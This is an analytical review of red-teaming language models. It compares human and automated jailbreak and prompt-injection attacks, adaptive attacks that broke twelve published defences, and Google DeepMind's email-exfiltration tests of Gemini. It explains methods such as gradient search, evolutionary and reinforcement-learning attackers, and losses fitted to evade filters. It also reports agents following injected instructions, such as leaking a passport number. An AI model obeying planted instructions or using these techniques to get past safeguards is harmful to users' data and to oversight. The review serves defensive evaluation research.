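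The automated results also did not predict which defence people would find harder to break. CYGNET looked safer than RR against automated attacks, but the human testers broke it more often.

Counting failures weakens Li and colleagues' claim that human testing is orders of magnitude more costly than automated attacks. On RR, the human testers' 124 successes took about 29 hours. If each of the other 116 requests took the full half-hour, the total is 87 hours, or 42 minutes per success. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, each success cost about $35, excluding the reviewers' time. GCG succeeded on 2.9% of the same requests, so at 50 to 90 cents a search, each success cost about $17 to $31.

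### Skill or setting

Differences in judging can't explain the gap, because the criteria were stricter for human attacks. Automated attacks counted as successful if they passed checks by GPT-4o and one reviewer, while human attacks also needed the tester's approval. The GPT-4o check removed between 6% and 12% of the human jailbreaks that reviewers had accepted. Without that check, the human success rate on RR would have been about 58%. Access can't explain the gap either, since GCG and AutoPrompt used the model's weights, which the testers did not have.

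The biggest difference in the setting is that the human testers could hold a conversation with the model. About 92% of their successful attempts took more than one turn. If that share applies to all 685 successes in the table, only about 57 took a single turn, or 6% of the 960 combinations of request and defence. The combined automated attacks averaged 22%. The testers had no one-turn limit, and they would surely have done better than 6% under one.

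The testers could also retry as often as they liked within the half-hour and choose among three temperatures, and a second or third tester attempted some requests. But nobody had tuned the settings of the automated attacks to these defences. GCG's results in the 2023 trojan contest had already shown how much such tuning can matter.

The testers' own comments are the best evidence of skill. One tester described a favourite approach that had worked on CYGNET but failed almost completely on LAT, and the new approach that replaced it. GCG cannot change its general approach, and PAIR can do so only as far as its attacker model happens to write something different.

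On DERTA, better settings might well close the gap. On LAT and RR, I would attribute much of the gap to people's use of several turns, but we can't tell from the study how much of the rest comes from experience and how much from extra attempts. The study didn't test people limited to one turn or automated attacks that used several. Li and colleagues suggest both experiments, and they warn against reading their results as proof that people are better testers. They had wanted to include a multi-turn automated attack, but no code was available for Crescendo, the obvious candidate.

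A further experiment removed the time limit and tested RMU, a method meant to erase hazardous biological knowledge from a model, on 43 questions that the altered model should no longer be able to answer. In 240 hours, the testers beat the six combined attacks by 25.6 points, but they succeeded less often than against any of the HarmBench defences. Li and colleagues suspect that the testers' lack of a technical background in biosecurity held them back.

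### When automation came out ahead

Mulla and colleagues studied Crucible, a public website where the security company Dreadnode posts puzzles. In many, the player has to extract a secret string that a model is set up to protect. In others, the player has to make a model write an exact phrase, read a hidden database table or run a system command. Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 people sent 214,271 messages to 30 of these puzzles.

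The website did not record who was using a script, so the researchers inferred it. They divided each person's messages into sessions, ending a session after a five-minute gap. Sessions with over 1,000 messages, or over 40 in a minute, counted as automated, and those with ten or fewer counted as manual. For the rest, they trained a classifier on features such as volume and regular timing, and counted a session it flagged as automated if either Claude 3.7 or GPT-4o also classified it that way. This gave 868 automated sessions out of 19,823, although the paper also reports that GPT-4o alone identified 881.

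The success rates are for pairs of one person and one puzzle.

| | Pairs | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated sessions only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Both automated and manual sessions | 187 | 63.1% |
| Any automation | 347 | 69.5% |
| Manual sessions only | about 6,300 | 47.6% |

The paper's abstract gives 5.2% as the proportion of users who used automation, but that figure matches the proportion of pairs (347 of the total), not the proportion of people.

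The players sent text to hosted models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral and read the replies, without using gradient search. Their scripts tried lists of variations, brute force or simple evolutionary methods. One script sent 614 messages to a database puzzle before a slight change of wording worked. These scripts did discrete search in a loose sense, but they were closer to repeated random attempts than to GCG.

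Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 puzzles. The last column gives estimates of how many people automated, based on the paper's rounded percentages.

| Puzzle and goal | By hand | Automated | People who automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| bear4: extract a secret from the instructions | 84% | 95% | 40 |
| puppeteer3: make the model write a set phrase | 52% | 72% | 32 |
| deeptweak: produce output that meets exact criteria | 0% | 56% | 16 |
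| popcorn: read a hidden database table | 0% | 50% | 22 |
| turtle: run an unauthorised command | 8% | 75% | 4 |
| brig1: run commands through a model with tools | 4% | 6% | 16 |
| extractor: draw out protected knowledge | 33% | 27% | 15 |
| librarian: read protected database contents | 41% | 25% | 4 |

Mulla and colleagues conclude that automation suits systematic exploration and that people still do better where a puzzle needs a creative leap, but the table doesn't support so clear a division. Popcorn and librarian are both database puzzles, yet automation did better on popcorn and people did better on librarian. The smaller group in each comparison had only about four people. The paper also gives a manual solving time for popcorn, although its own results show that nobody solved it by hand.

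The difference in speed is clearer. Successful manual attempts took a median of 1.5 minutes, and successful automated ones took 11.6 minutes. But the researchers point out that anyone who can solve a puzzle in two minutes has no reason to write a script.

### Who chose to automate

Almost none of automation's 22-point advantage seems to come from people using it mainly on easier puzzles. If everyone who automated had instead solved each puzzle at its manual rate, they would have solved about 48%, almost exactly the manual average.

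Differences between the people who automate and those who don't could explain much of the gap in success rates. Someone who writes a script for a puzzle probably programs well and has decided to keep trying. The labelling also mixes persistence with method, because a visitor who sends three messages and leaves counts as a manual failure. Half the users sent 18 messages or fewer across all the puzzles they tried, and 41.1% never solved one. A user-puzzle pair with both kinds of session counts as automated even if a person typed the message that solved the puzzle.

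The number of messages also matters, though it is hard to say how much. The paper gives an average of 472.5 messages for an automated session and 8 for a manual one. At 472.5 messages each, the 868 automated sessions would have sent about 410,000 messages, nearly twice the total in the data. The totals imply an average closer to 70 messages per automated session.

Crucible's results are good evidence that people who automate succeed more often, but only weak evidence that automating would make a given person more successful. Testing that would require an experiment that randomly assigned players to automated or manual attacks.

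### Why both results can be right

Scale AI's programs were finished algorithms that ran unchanged on every defence. On Crucible, a person chose or wrote a script for a particular puzzle, and in more than half of the automated pairs also worked on the puzzle by hand. The "automated" side was largely human testers using scripts to repeat attempts, so its better results than the manual testers' are weak evidence of how GCG would compare with either group.

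The two tasks also favour different methods. A script can check at once whether a secret string is right, and the attacker can use a fragment or an error message to decide what to vary next. When checks are quick and attempts are unlimited, making many attempts is an advantage. An attack on a HarmBench request succeeds only if the model gives a full, usable answer to a forbidden question. Scale AI's testers often got such an answer in stages, using one reply to decide what to ask next, and a search for a single string has no equivalent.

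On this reading, people should keep their advantage where exposing a failure takes a conversation, as long as programs can't conduct one well. Programs have since become better at this. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) ran Crescendo automatically against the open model Llama Scout and reports success on every goal it tried, in two categories of harm. The test had no human testers for comparison, and the model was an easy target, since attacks with no added disguise worked 80% of the time.

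### People against trained attackers

OpenAI wrote in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* that automated testers tended either to repeat known strategies or to come up with new ones that didn't work. By 2026 it was reporting the opposite. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that OpenAI trained to write prompt injections. The model tries a draft on an AI assistant, revises it based on what the assistant does, and then submits one version. During training, the attacker earned a reward when an injection worked, and the assistants earned one for resisting it and finishing their task. As both sides improved, old attacks stopped working.

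In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. OpenAI then ran its own attacker, GPT-Red, on scenarios from the contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. According to OpenAI, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and people in 13%.

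This comparison is also uneven, but in the machine's favour. Nasr and colleagues point out that open contests mix experts with beginners and people who submit the same thing repeatedly, so an average understates what a good attacker can do. GPT-Red could also test drafts before submitting one, and it had trained against OpenAI's earlier models. Training doesn't fully explain the result, though, because the ordinary GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human average with a single attempt and no practice, and clearly beat it once it could test drafts on the target.

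Trying attacks in sequence seems to help a good deal on its own. In a separate test by Wallace and colleagues, an untrained attacker model succeeded more often when it could learn from each reply than when it made the same number of independent attempts. Scale AI's testers had this advantage over GCG in 2024.

OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. None of the human attacks from the contest worked on that model, though one was mistakenly graded as a success. GPT-Red still succeeded in just under 4% of attempts, so a developer who replayed only the human attacks would have missed the model's remaining vulnerability.

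Anthropic reports a similar shift with Anvil, a system built on its model Claude. In a bounty programme for its biosecurity filter, human testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for one of eight questions and weaker ones for three more. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, says that Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than people had in 23 of 24 biosecurity tests and tied in the other. In a test for leaks of the model's private reasoning, Anvil found the first substantial leak after 435 requests, compared with about 102,200 for human experts.

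Those 430 hours also show how much the human time needed has risen since Scale AI's study, where it was a quarter of an hour. For a newer filter, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports over 1,700 hours of human testing in which nobody found a jailbreak that reliably drew detailed answers to every target question. The hours aren't directly comparable, because a universal jailbreak is much harder to find than one success on one request, but no HarmBench success in the 2024 study took more than 30 minutes.

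I think trained attackers now have an advantage over most people when the goal is already written down, success can be checked reliably and repeated attempts are possible. These attackers are language models that plan and revise, not searches over tokens. OpenAI's comparison included no gradient method, and Wallace and colleagues call discrete optimisation "distinct and complementary" to their approach. The comparison contains no improvement on GCG's 2.9% against RR and LAT.

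People still have the advantage in deciding what to look for. Wallace and colleagues note that human testers may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try. Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, argue more broadly that automation should build up testers' skills instead of replacing them. Their evidence is an analogy with content moderation, where automated systems removed pictures of breastfeeding that broke no rules and missed hate speech during the crisis in Myanmar. They argue that identifying misinformation and bias likewise depends on local knowledge that a standard test leaves out. Their doubt that automated attacks can adapt their tactics now looks mistaken, but a program rewarded for extracting data will not detect that a reply is insulting in a particular community unless someone has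 set it to search for such insults.

Companies still pay people to attack models. In October 2026 Gray Swan offered $300,000 in prizes for new ways to jailbreak leading models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

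## Twelve defences tested again by attackers who adapt

Scale AI's 2024 comparison ran the same six automated attacks, at their default settings, against every defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, released in October 2025, Nasr and thirteen colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations instead adapted their attacks to twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

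Earlier defences for image classifiers, including those published at leading conferences, were repeatedly broken by variants of known attacks, until researchers expected every new defence to be tested against an attack written specifically for it. Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers working on language models have dropped this standard. Many replay a fixed list of old prompts, or run a stock algorithm such as GCG without adjusting it.

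### Four steps and four attackers

All the attacks in the study repeat four steps: propose some strings, score them, select the promising ones, and update how the next strings are produced. GCG follows these steps, and so does a person attacking a model through a chat window.

| Attacker | Proposes | Scores by | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | token swaps that the gradient favours | loss of a target output | the suffix |
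| Reinforcement learning | strings from a language model | a formula written for each defence | the language model's weights |
| Evolutionary search | a language model's rewrites of earlier strings | another model's rating and comments | a pool of good strings |
| People | text of their own | watching what the system does | their ideas |

The reinforcement-learning attacker started as a model with no safety training, and its instructions included the methods section of the paper on the defence. In each session it made five attempts, reading the defended system's reply and a score after each one, and the best of the five counted. It ran 32 sessions for each request. The training method, GRPO, compares each session's score r with those of the other sessions in its group:

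advantage = (r − average score) / standard deviation of the scores.

If four sessions score 2, 2, 2 and 6, the last has an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6 each. Training then makes the text from the last session more likely. If every session scores zero, no session has an advantage and the model learns nothing, so the score has to reward partial progress.

When scores are graded, an attacker can exploit the scoring itself, as happened with the toxicity classifier in the GPT-2 audit. In one test the attacker could choose both the target phrase and the text around it, and it raised its score through repetition, which revealed nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked every successful attack by hand.

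### Searching without a gradient

The evolutionary search needs only the defended system's visible behaviour. Suppose a tester wants text on a web page to make an assistant add "The teapot is blue" to its summary of the page. The assistant ignores the first text, mentions a teapot after the second, and mentions a blue teapot after the third, but never writes the exact sentence. A yes-or-no check scores all three as failures, whereas a critic model might rate them 1, 4 and 6 out of 10 and comment on each reply. A second model, the mutator, uses the texts, replies, ratings and comments to write eight new versions.

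The program sorts texts into a grid by their length and by how much they differ from the others, and keeps the best one in each cell, because keeping only the highest-rated text could leave the search stuck. A short text rated 4 is kept even when a long one is rated 6. The program also maintains several pools. Nasr and colleagues doubt that these details matter much, because a simpler version with a single pool did worse in only a few settings.

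The search could send up to 800 queries per scenario, while a standard GCG run scores 256,000 strings. These counts are not comparable measures of effort, because each query here runs a complete AI agent and a large model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) writes the candidates.

### Results for the twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues ran this search against eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent uses tools such as email and a calendar. Each scenario pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, such as sending an unauthorised email. The attacker's text is placed in material that the agent reads while doing the task, and a program checks whether the agent took the unauthorised action. They used 80 of these pairs.

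In the table, "reported" marks a figure from the defence's own paper. The other earlier rates come from Nasr and colleagues' test of AgentDojo's standard injection template on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their paper gives the original rates for RPO, Circuit Breakers and StruQ only in a chart.

| Family | Defence | Earlier rate | Adaptive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting: markers separate trusted text from the rest | 28% | 99% |
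| | Prompt sandwiching: the user's request appears again after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% |
| | RPO: a protective text found by gradient search | – | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers: training disrupts harmful internal activations | – | 100% |
| | StruQ: training separates instructions from data | – | 100% |
| | Meta-SecAlign: training favours the user's instruction over an injected one | 2%, reported | 96% |
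| Filtering | Protect AI: a small classifier | 15% | 90% |
| | PromptGuard: a small classifier | 26% | 94% |
| | PIGuard: a small classifier | 0% | 71% |
| | Model Armor: Google's commercial filter | 28% | 90% |
| Secret signals | Data Sentinel: a second model must repeat a secret key after reading the text | near 0%, reported | every case |
| | MELON: a second run without the user's request shows which actions the text causes | 0% | 89% |

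The results for RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel came from reinforcement learning, and the rest came from the evolutionary search. Circuit Breakers is called RR in Scale AI's study, where it held up well against automated attacks.

The families failed for different reasons. Prompting defences restate what the user wants, but the model still has to determine whether the other text is relevant. The trained models had learned from examples unlike the new attacks. Many of the strings that passed the filters looked harmless out of context, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block ordinary text. A secret signal helps only if an attack disturbs it, and an attacker can search for strings that leave it unchanged.

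PIGuard was the best of the filters at stopping attacks, but it reduced the share of tasks Gemini completed with no attack under way from 74% to 39%. A filter that blocked everything would stop every attack, but overblocking does not fully explain PIGuard's result, because Protect AI's filter reduced task completion just as much and let more attacks through.

### What the base model contributes

The template succeeded in 30% of scenarios on Gemini with no defence, so Spotlighting, PromptGuard and Model Armor stopped hardly any attacks even in the static test. Nasr and colleagues mention static attack success rates as low as 1% for the two prompting defences on AgentDojo. That figure matches Spotlighting on top of Meta-SecAlign, a model on which the template succeeded only 5% of the time without Spotlighting.

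The adaptive rates also depend on the model. The last two columns give the median number of queries before the first success, excluding scenarios where the search failed.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Queries, Gemini | Queries, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 75% | 13 | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 47% | 14 | 73.5 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 95% | 69% | 14 | 38 |
| Protect AI | 90% | 81% | 30 | 81 |
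| PromptGuard | 94% | 75% | 21 | 45 |
| PIGuard | 71% | 49% | 46 | 82 |
| Model Armor | 90% | 56% | 22 | 76 |
| MELON | 89% | 71% | 20 | 110 |

On GPT-5 Mini, the static template failed every time, with or without a defence. The search broke the model in three scenarios out of four, so a developer who relied on the template would have missed these vulnerabilities.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no robustness, but their GPT-5 Mini results don't support this for Spotlighting. It cut the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, too large a drop to put down to chance with 80 scenarios. The headline success rate of "above 90% for most" describes results on the weaker models. On GPT-5 Mini, the rate was no higher than 81% against any defence, although Nasr and colleagues expect that several parallel runs per scenario would raise these rates.

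A static test can only understate what an attacker can do. Let sᵢ(x) be 1 if string x succeeds in scenario i and 0 otherwise. With one fixed template x₀ and n scenarios,

static rate = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(x₀) ≤ (1/n) Σ maxₓ sᵢ(x).

The right-hand side is the share of scenarios in which at least one string works, and x₀ is only one string. An adaptive search tries more strings, so its result is usually closer to the true value, but it is still a lower bound. An attacker can therefore succeed against PIGuard in at least 71% of those scenarios.

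### Meta-SecAlign and training on examples

Meta-SecAlign shows most clearly how a careful defence can do well in static tests and still fail. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, put untrusted text into a separate type of message and train the model to ignore any instructions there. A training example might ask for a recipe and supply the word "omelette" as data, followed by an injected question about the history of yoga. The preferred reply is the recipe and the rejected one answers the question about yoga. If p₀ is the model before this training and p the model during it, the loss is

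−log σ(β [log(p(preferred)/p₀(preferred)) − log(p(rejected)/p₀(rejected))]),

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the effect. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the rejected reply to the preferred one.

An earlier version, SecAlign, always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, so models learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, even the user's. Llama 3.3 70B trained this way completed only 6.2% of its tasks on AgentDojo. Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the injections at the beginning and uses the original model's replies as training examples. The same model trained with Meta-SecAlign completed 84.5%, and the success rate of static injections fell from 14.7% to 1.9%.

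Nasr and colleagues' search then succeeded 96% of the time. The training examples contained only simple injections, and the model did not learn a rule broad enough to cover the ones the search found. Chen and colleagues accept that their model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that training needs to generate new attacks as the model changes, as R2D2 did with GCG strings. The attacks also have to be varied. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites an experiment that added machine-generated attacks built on just two templates to a model's training. An unfamiliar kind of attack then succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%.

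### Gradient search, unchanged and fitted

Nasr and colleagues call gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable" and recommend methods that work directly in text. They base this on the difficulty of the search and on earlier work, not on their own results. They tested the published version of GCG, by Zou and colleagues, against only one defence, RPO. It succeeded 96% of the time, two percentage points less than reinforcement learning.

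GCG can be used against RPO without modification. RPO's protective text is part of the prompt, so an attacker with the weights can leave it in place and compute the usual loss, and the gradient then takes the defence into account. Running GCG on the unprotected model and replaying the suffixes against RPO would be a static test instead. The paper gives no success rate for GCG on the same model without RPO, so we cannot tell whether RPO made the attack any harder.

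A separate filter is a different problem, because the target model's loss contains no information about the filter's verdict. The attacker has to fit the objective to the defence by adding a term for the filter, much as the searches for fluent text added one for perplexity:

L = −log p(target | input) − w log p(filter says "safe" | input).

In an example with invented numbers, a filter sits in front of a model that should never write "The teapot is blue", and the weight w is 1.

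| | Loss on the target | Filter's probability of "safe" | Fitted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| String A | 0.1 | 0.01 | 4.7 |
| String B | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.6 |

The original GCG selects string A, which the filter blocks. The fitted version selects string B, which is slightly worse at producing the sentence but passes the filter. A tester who ran only the original version might overestimate the filter's protection. The reinforcement-learning attack on Data Sentinel used a fitted score, which combined the perplexity of the target with 1.5 times the perplexity of the secret key under the detecting model.

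Other studies suggest that gradient search works well in some settings but not others. Chen and colleagues ran GCG on their 70-billion-parameter model using AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of everyday instructions. GCG succeeded 47.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for static injections. Damianakis and Psounis cite a 2025 study in which white-box adaptive attacks got past each of eight defences for AI agents more than half of the time.

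Against agents, though, search in ordinary language has done better than GCG. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) adapted GCG and TAP to AgentDojo. On the small model Qwen3-4B, GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time and TAP 45.2%. They attribute the gap to GCG's instability under a reasonable compute budget. But GPT-5, a far stronger model, wrote TAP's injections, which may explain part of its lead.

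Hofer and colleagues found that GCG worked better when its target was a plain sentence, along the lines of "I will add tea to the shopping list", than when it was the exact tool call. The attack still fails unless the agent makes the call, but a tool call is long and one wrong character can break it. They also placed optimised tokens both before and after the attacker's instruction, and discarded any string that would split into different tokens when the agent read it. GCG's success rate on agents depends on choices like these as well as on the agent's robustness.

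### One program against a crowd

Over 500 people entered the study's contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes. They wrote text for an agent to come across during a task, and could watch its reasoning and tool calls. The organisers hid the models' names and did not reveal which challenges included a defence. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used, to encourage entrants to keep improving a string that already worked.

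Twenty-nine scenarios appeared in both the contest and the search experiments. The search succeeded in 20 of them (69%), while at least one person succeeded in every one. The search therefore missed a working string in each of the nine scenarios where it failed.

The comparison between people and the automated search is uneven, because several hundred people might try a scenario, while the search had one run with no restart. The best participant needed as few as 50 queries, but 300 people sending 50 each would send 15,000 in total, compared with the search's 800.

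Individual people's results are much closer to the search's. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues point out that people also put more effort into some scenarios than others. They think the search would do a good deal better with several independent runs, since its results vary widely from run to run.

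The share of successful submissions is a poor measure of the defences. With PromptGuard in front of Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions worked, compared with 9.3% without it. A filter can hardly help an attacker, so the difference probably comes from who took part and what they had learned from other challenges. The contest's results list 0.0% for GPT-5 in the Protect AI challenge, although, according to the paper, competitors beat every challenge. The successes may have been too rare to show after rounding.

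### Objections to the study

The study set no limit on computation, which could make its attackers stronger than any real attacker. This hardly matters for the evolutionary search, because half of the successful searches needed no more than 110 queries for every combination of model and defence tested on AgentDojo. The reinforcement-learning attacks are harder to judge, because they made at least 160 attempts per request and also trained a model, and Nasr and colleagues don't report how much computation this took.

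A more serious complaint is that the search attacker received each filter's verdict and confidence score, which a deployed service would normally hide. An attacker can download an open filter and read its scores, but can't do this with Model Armor, which is proprietary. Still, participants in the contest got past the filters hundreds of times without these scores. Secrecy did give MELON some protection. On Llama 3.3, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the mutator had no information that MELON was there, and 95% when it had information about how MELON worked.

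The twelve defences cannot be ranked by these rates, because the researchers used different benchmarks and models, and gave each defence the attacker they expected to do best. StruQ's 100% means that the attacker always got a model to print a set phrase, while PIGuard's 71% is for unauthorised actions by an agent. The researchers say they did not intend a ranking.

The choice of defences limits the study's conclusion more. The study excludes systems that plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because in most AgentDojo scenarios an injection could not then change the plan. Such systems suit fewer tasks and make the agent less useful, but excluding them means the study covers only defences that an attacker had some chance of beating.

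### Newer models and stronger attackers

Later studies have mostly found the same gap between static and adaptive tests, though its size varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful static attack on each of several defences with the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 points. PIGuard, MELON and Meta-SecAlign did well against static attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded against them up to 50% of the time.

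An attacker doesn't need specialised software either. *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary tools for improving prompts to maximise a danger score from 0 to 1. The average for Qwen3-8B rose from 0.09 to 0.79. GPT-5.1 assigned the score being maximised, so some of the increase may come from text that it rated as more dangerous than it was.

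Some recent models resist much better. Damianakis and Psounis ran four adaptive attackers against Claude Haiku 5.5 on 97 AgentDojo scenarios, some with hundreds of attempts per scenario. The standard template alone succeeded in 4.1% of scenarios and the best attacker in 6.2%. On the open model Qwen3.6-35B, the same template succeeded in 10.4% and the best attacker in 84.1%.

Their method also counts how many techniques work, which the success rate doesn't measure. With 529 attempts per scenario on Qwen3.6-35B, refining one good template broke 67.0% of scenarios using 20 of the 34 techniques in their catalogue. Working through the whole catalogue broke only 42.9% of scenarios but found 31 techniques that worked. A developer who trained a model on the first set of attacks would have no examples of many techniques in the second.

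Low rates like Haiku's may also reflect weak attackers. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) replaced the single mutator with 16 agents in teams of two. The agents shared notes, saw one another's best strings and could make 320 attempts in total. They tried to trigger harmless tool calls unrelated to the user's task, such as logging a health reading while the target agent booked a tutor. Because the target had no reason to refuse the calls themselves, this tested whether it would follow instructions from the wrong source.

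Three smaller Gemini models failed in every scenario to attack Gemini 4 Argon successfully within 150 attempts. When Argon attacked a copy of itself, it succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and 34% with the full budget. A tester using only the smaller models would have missed these weaknesses. Kurakin and colleagues had switched off Google's protections outside the model, so these rates do not measure the finished product's resistance. The full attack succeeded against the open models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 in 99% of scenarios.

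### Defences outside the model

The most striking success for a defence came in April 2026. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* put three secret strings in a chatbot's standing instructions and had an adaptive attacker try to extract them, with ten prompts per round. Security rules, input checks and three other defences all survived 25 rounds without a near-complete leak. All five had failed by round 277, the first of them at round 39. A filter in the application's own code, which blocked any reply containing text from the instructions, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. (The paper describes six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000, so the total may cover only one of the two configurations it tested.)

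The test counted a reply as a leak only if it contained much the same text as the filter blocked. A reply that encoded or reworded a secret could pass the filter and still score zero, so the test could hardly have recorded a failure. The paper acknowledges this limitation. It also tested only single messages, and its lead authors work for Swept AI, which sells the kind of testing the paper recommends.

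The experiment does not show that the filter was needed to protect the secrets. With every defence except the filter in place, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the highest score was 0.10. Each secret adds 0.30 to the score, so none of these replies contained one.

Code that checks for a known string has the advantage that no prompt can change how the check works. But the developer has to know the string beforehand, and nobody can list every dangerous answer to a chemistry question or every email that an agent should not send.

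Other systems restrict an agent's actions instead of searching its replies for fixed text. Damianakis and Psounis took injections that had worked on Qwen3.6-35B and replayed them against three such systems. Between 2.6% and 8.3% worked again, and the systems reduced the agent's usefulness by 18 to 32 points. This was a static test, as they note, so an attacker who adapted might do better. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which the attacker knows the rules that restrict the agent and optimises strings against the working system. The paper leaves open whether these defences would fail as the earlier ones did.

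## Automated attacks inside a developer: Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini

Nasr and colleagues attacked defences that others had already published. A developer can start earlier, by attacking a model before release and changing it in response. Google DeepMind described such a programme in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, released in May 2025. The team runs a suite of automated attacks against past and current versions of Gemini, and plans to run it against future ones.

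An assistant that can call functions is useful because it can reach a user's data, but some of those functions also bring in text written by strangers. In announcing the study, Google DeepMind (2025) called the manual search for the weaknesses this creates slow and inefficient, especially when models change quickly. A program can repeat the whole test whenever the weights change, whereas a person would have to start the search again.

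### An email assistant with something to leak

In the test scenario, the assistant can read and send email. Its context contains an invented conversation in which the user has mentioned something private, such as a passport number. The user then asks for a summary of the latest email, which the attacker wrote. The attack succeeds if the assistant sends the private information to the attacker's address.

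This makes judging much easier than in the jailbreak studies, because a program can check whether an email containing the passport number went to the wrong address, and nobody has to decide whether a piece of prose is harmful enough. But the scenario covers only one kind of harm. An assistant that never leaks a passport number might still delete a file if a stranger's email contained instructions to do so.

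Only one of the suite's four attacks, Beam Search, searches over tokens. It starts with a plain instruction to send the data. If the assistant doesn't comply, the program adds random tokens to the end, measures the probability of success again, and keeps the additions that raise it. In an invented example, the goal is to make the assistant email a friend the sentence "The teapot is blue", and the plain instruction has a 2% chance of working. If three random additions change this to 1%, 3% and 6%, the program keeps the third and tries more tokens after it. GCG also scores its candidates exactly, but it uses a gradient to choose which ones to score, while Beam Search chooses them at random.

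The other three attacks, Actor Critic, TAP and Linear Generation, use a language model to write injections in ordinary language. In Actor Critic, the attacking model receives the probability that its last injection would succeed and revises the text to raise that probability. TAP adapts the branching search from the jailbreak studies to leaking data and uses only the assistant's text.

Beam Search and Actor Critic need the model's probabilities, which a developer always has but a commercial service may not return. TAP needs only the model's replies, so it is closer to what an outsider could do.

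Google DeepMind did not test GCG, although it has the weights that GCG needs, so the results don't show how well Gemini would withstand gradient search. They do show that an attacker can succeed without it, and according to the study an attack costs under $10. That is not much of a barrier to someone who wants a stranger's passport number, and a developer could easily afford to repeat the test on every new version.

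### Defences that worked until the attacks adapted

Google DeepMind first tried defences that can be added to Gemini without retraining it. They included Spotlighting, which marks off untrusted text, and self-reflection, in which the model checks for signs of manipulation. In the non-adaptive tests, the attacks took no account of the defence, and several defences cut the success rate considerably. In the adaptive tests, the search ran with the defence in place, so every score reflected the defence's effect. Google DeepMind reports that Spotlighting and self-reflection were much less effective in these tests.

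The choice of attack can distort the test of a defence even when no attack has been adapted to that defence. A team that tested the study's perplexity filter with only Beam Search would have thought it fairly good, but the filter missed every injection from two of the attacks that produce readable text.

### Training Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks

The team then used the automated attacks to produce a large set of realistic conversations containing effective injections, and fine-tuned Gemini itself on them to give the response the user had asked for. In the email scenario, that response was an ordinary summary that ignored the injected instruction. Training the model to refuse instead would have let anyone disable the assistant by sending it a suspicious email.

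Google DeepMind says that this training lowered the attack success rate without significantly affecting performance on normal tasks. Some injections still worked when the team reran the attacks on the trained model, and Google DeepMind acknowledges in its announcement that no model is completely immune. The company's stated aim is to make attacks harder and more expensive.

Outsiders can search for attacks on a model whose weights are public, and can fine-tune a copy. But only Google can test a version of Gemini before its release, use its internal probabilities, and put the fix into the model that people use.

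Google DeepMind used the same attack algorithms to produce the training examples and to evaluate the trained model, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. The evaluation ran new searches, so the model could not pass by memorising strings, but it could still have learned what the output of those four algorithms tends to look like. The lower success rate may therefore reflect both a better ability to ignore instructions in emails and recognition of a familiar style, and the test can't separate the two. R2D2 resisted GCG after training against it but remained vulnerable to TAP, which suggests that the second effect can be large.

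Google DeepMind tried to reduce this risk by training on a broad variety of attacks. According to Damianakis and Psounis, it did so because models trained on handwritten attacks may not resist unfamiliar ones. They also cite work on jailbreaks in which models trained on the same amount of data resisted unseen attacks better when the examples covered more kinds of skill.

Damianakis and Psounis cite a similar problem from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report published with the model. Anthropic trained the model to recognise injections in the results returned by tools, but early versions then became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user had pasted into the conversation. A test limited to tool results would have shown the improvement but missed the greater vulnerability to pasted text.

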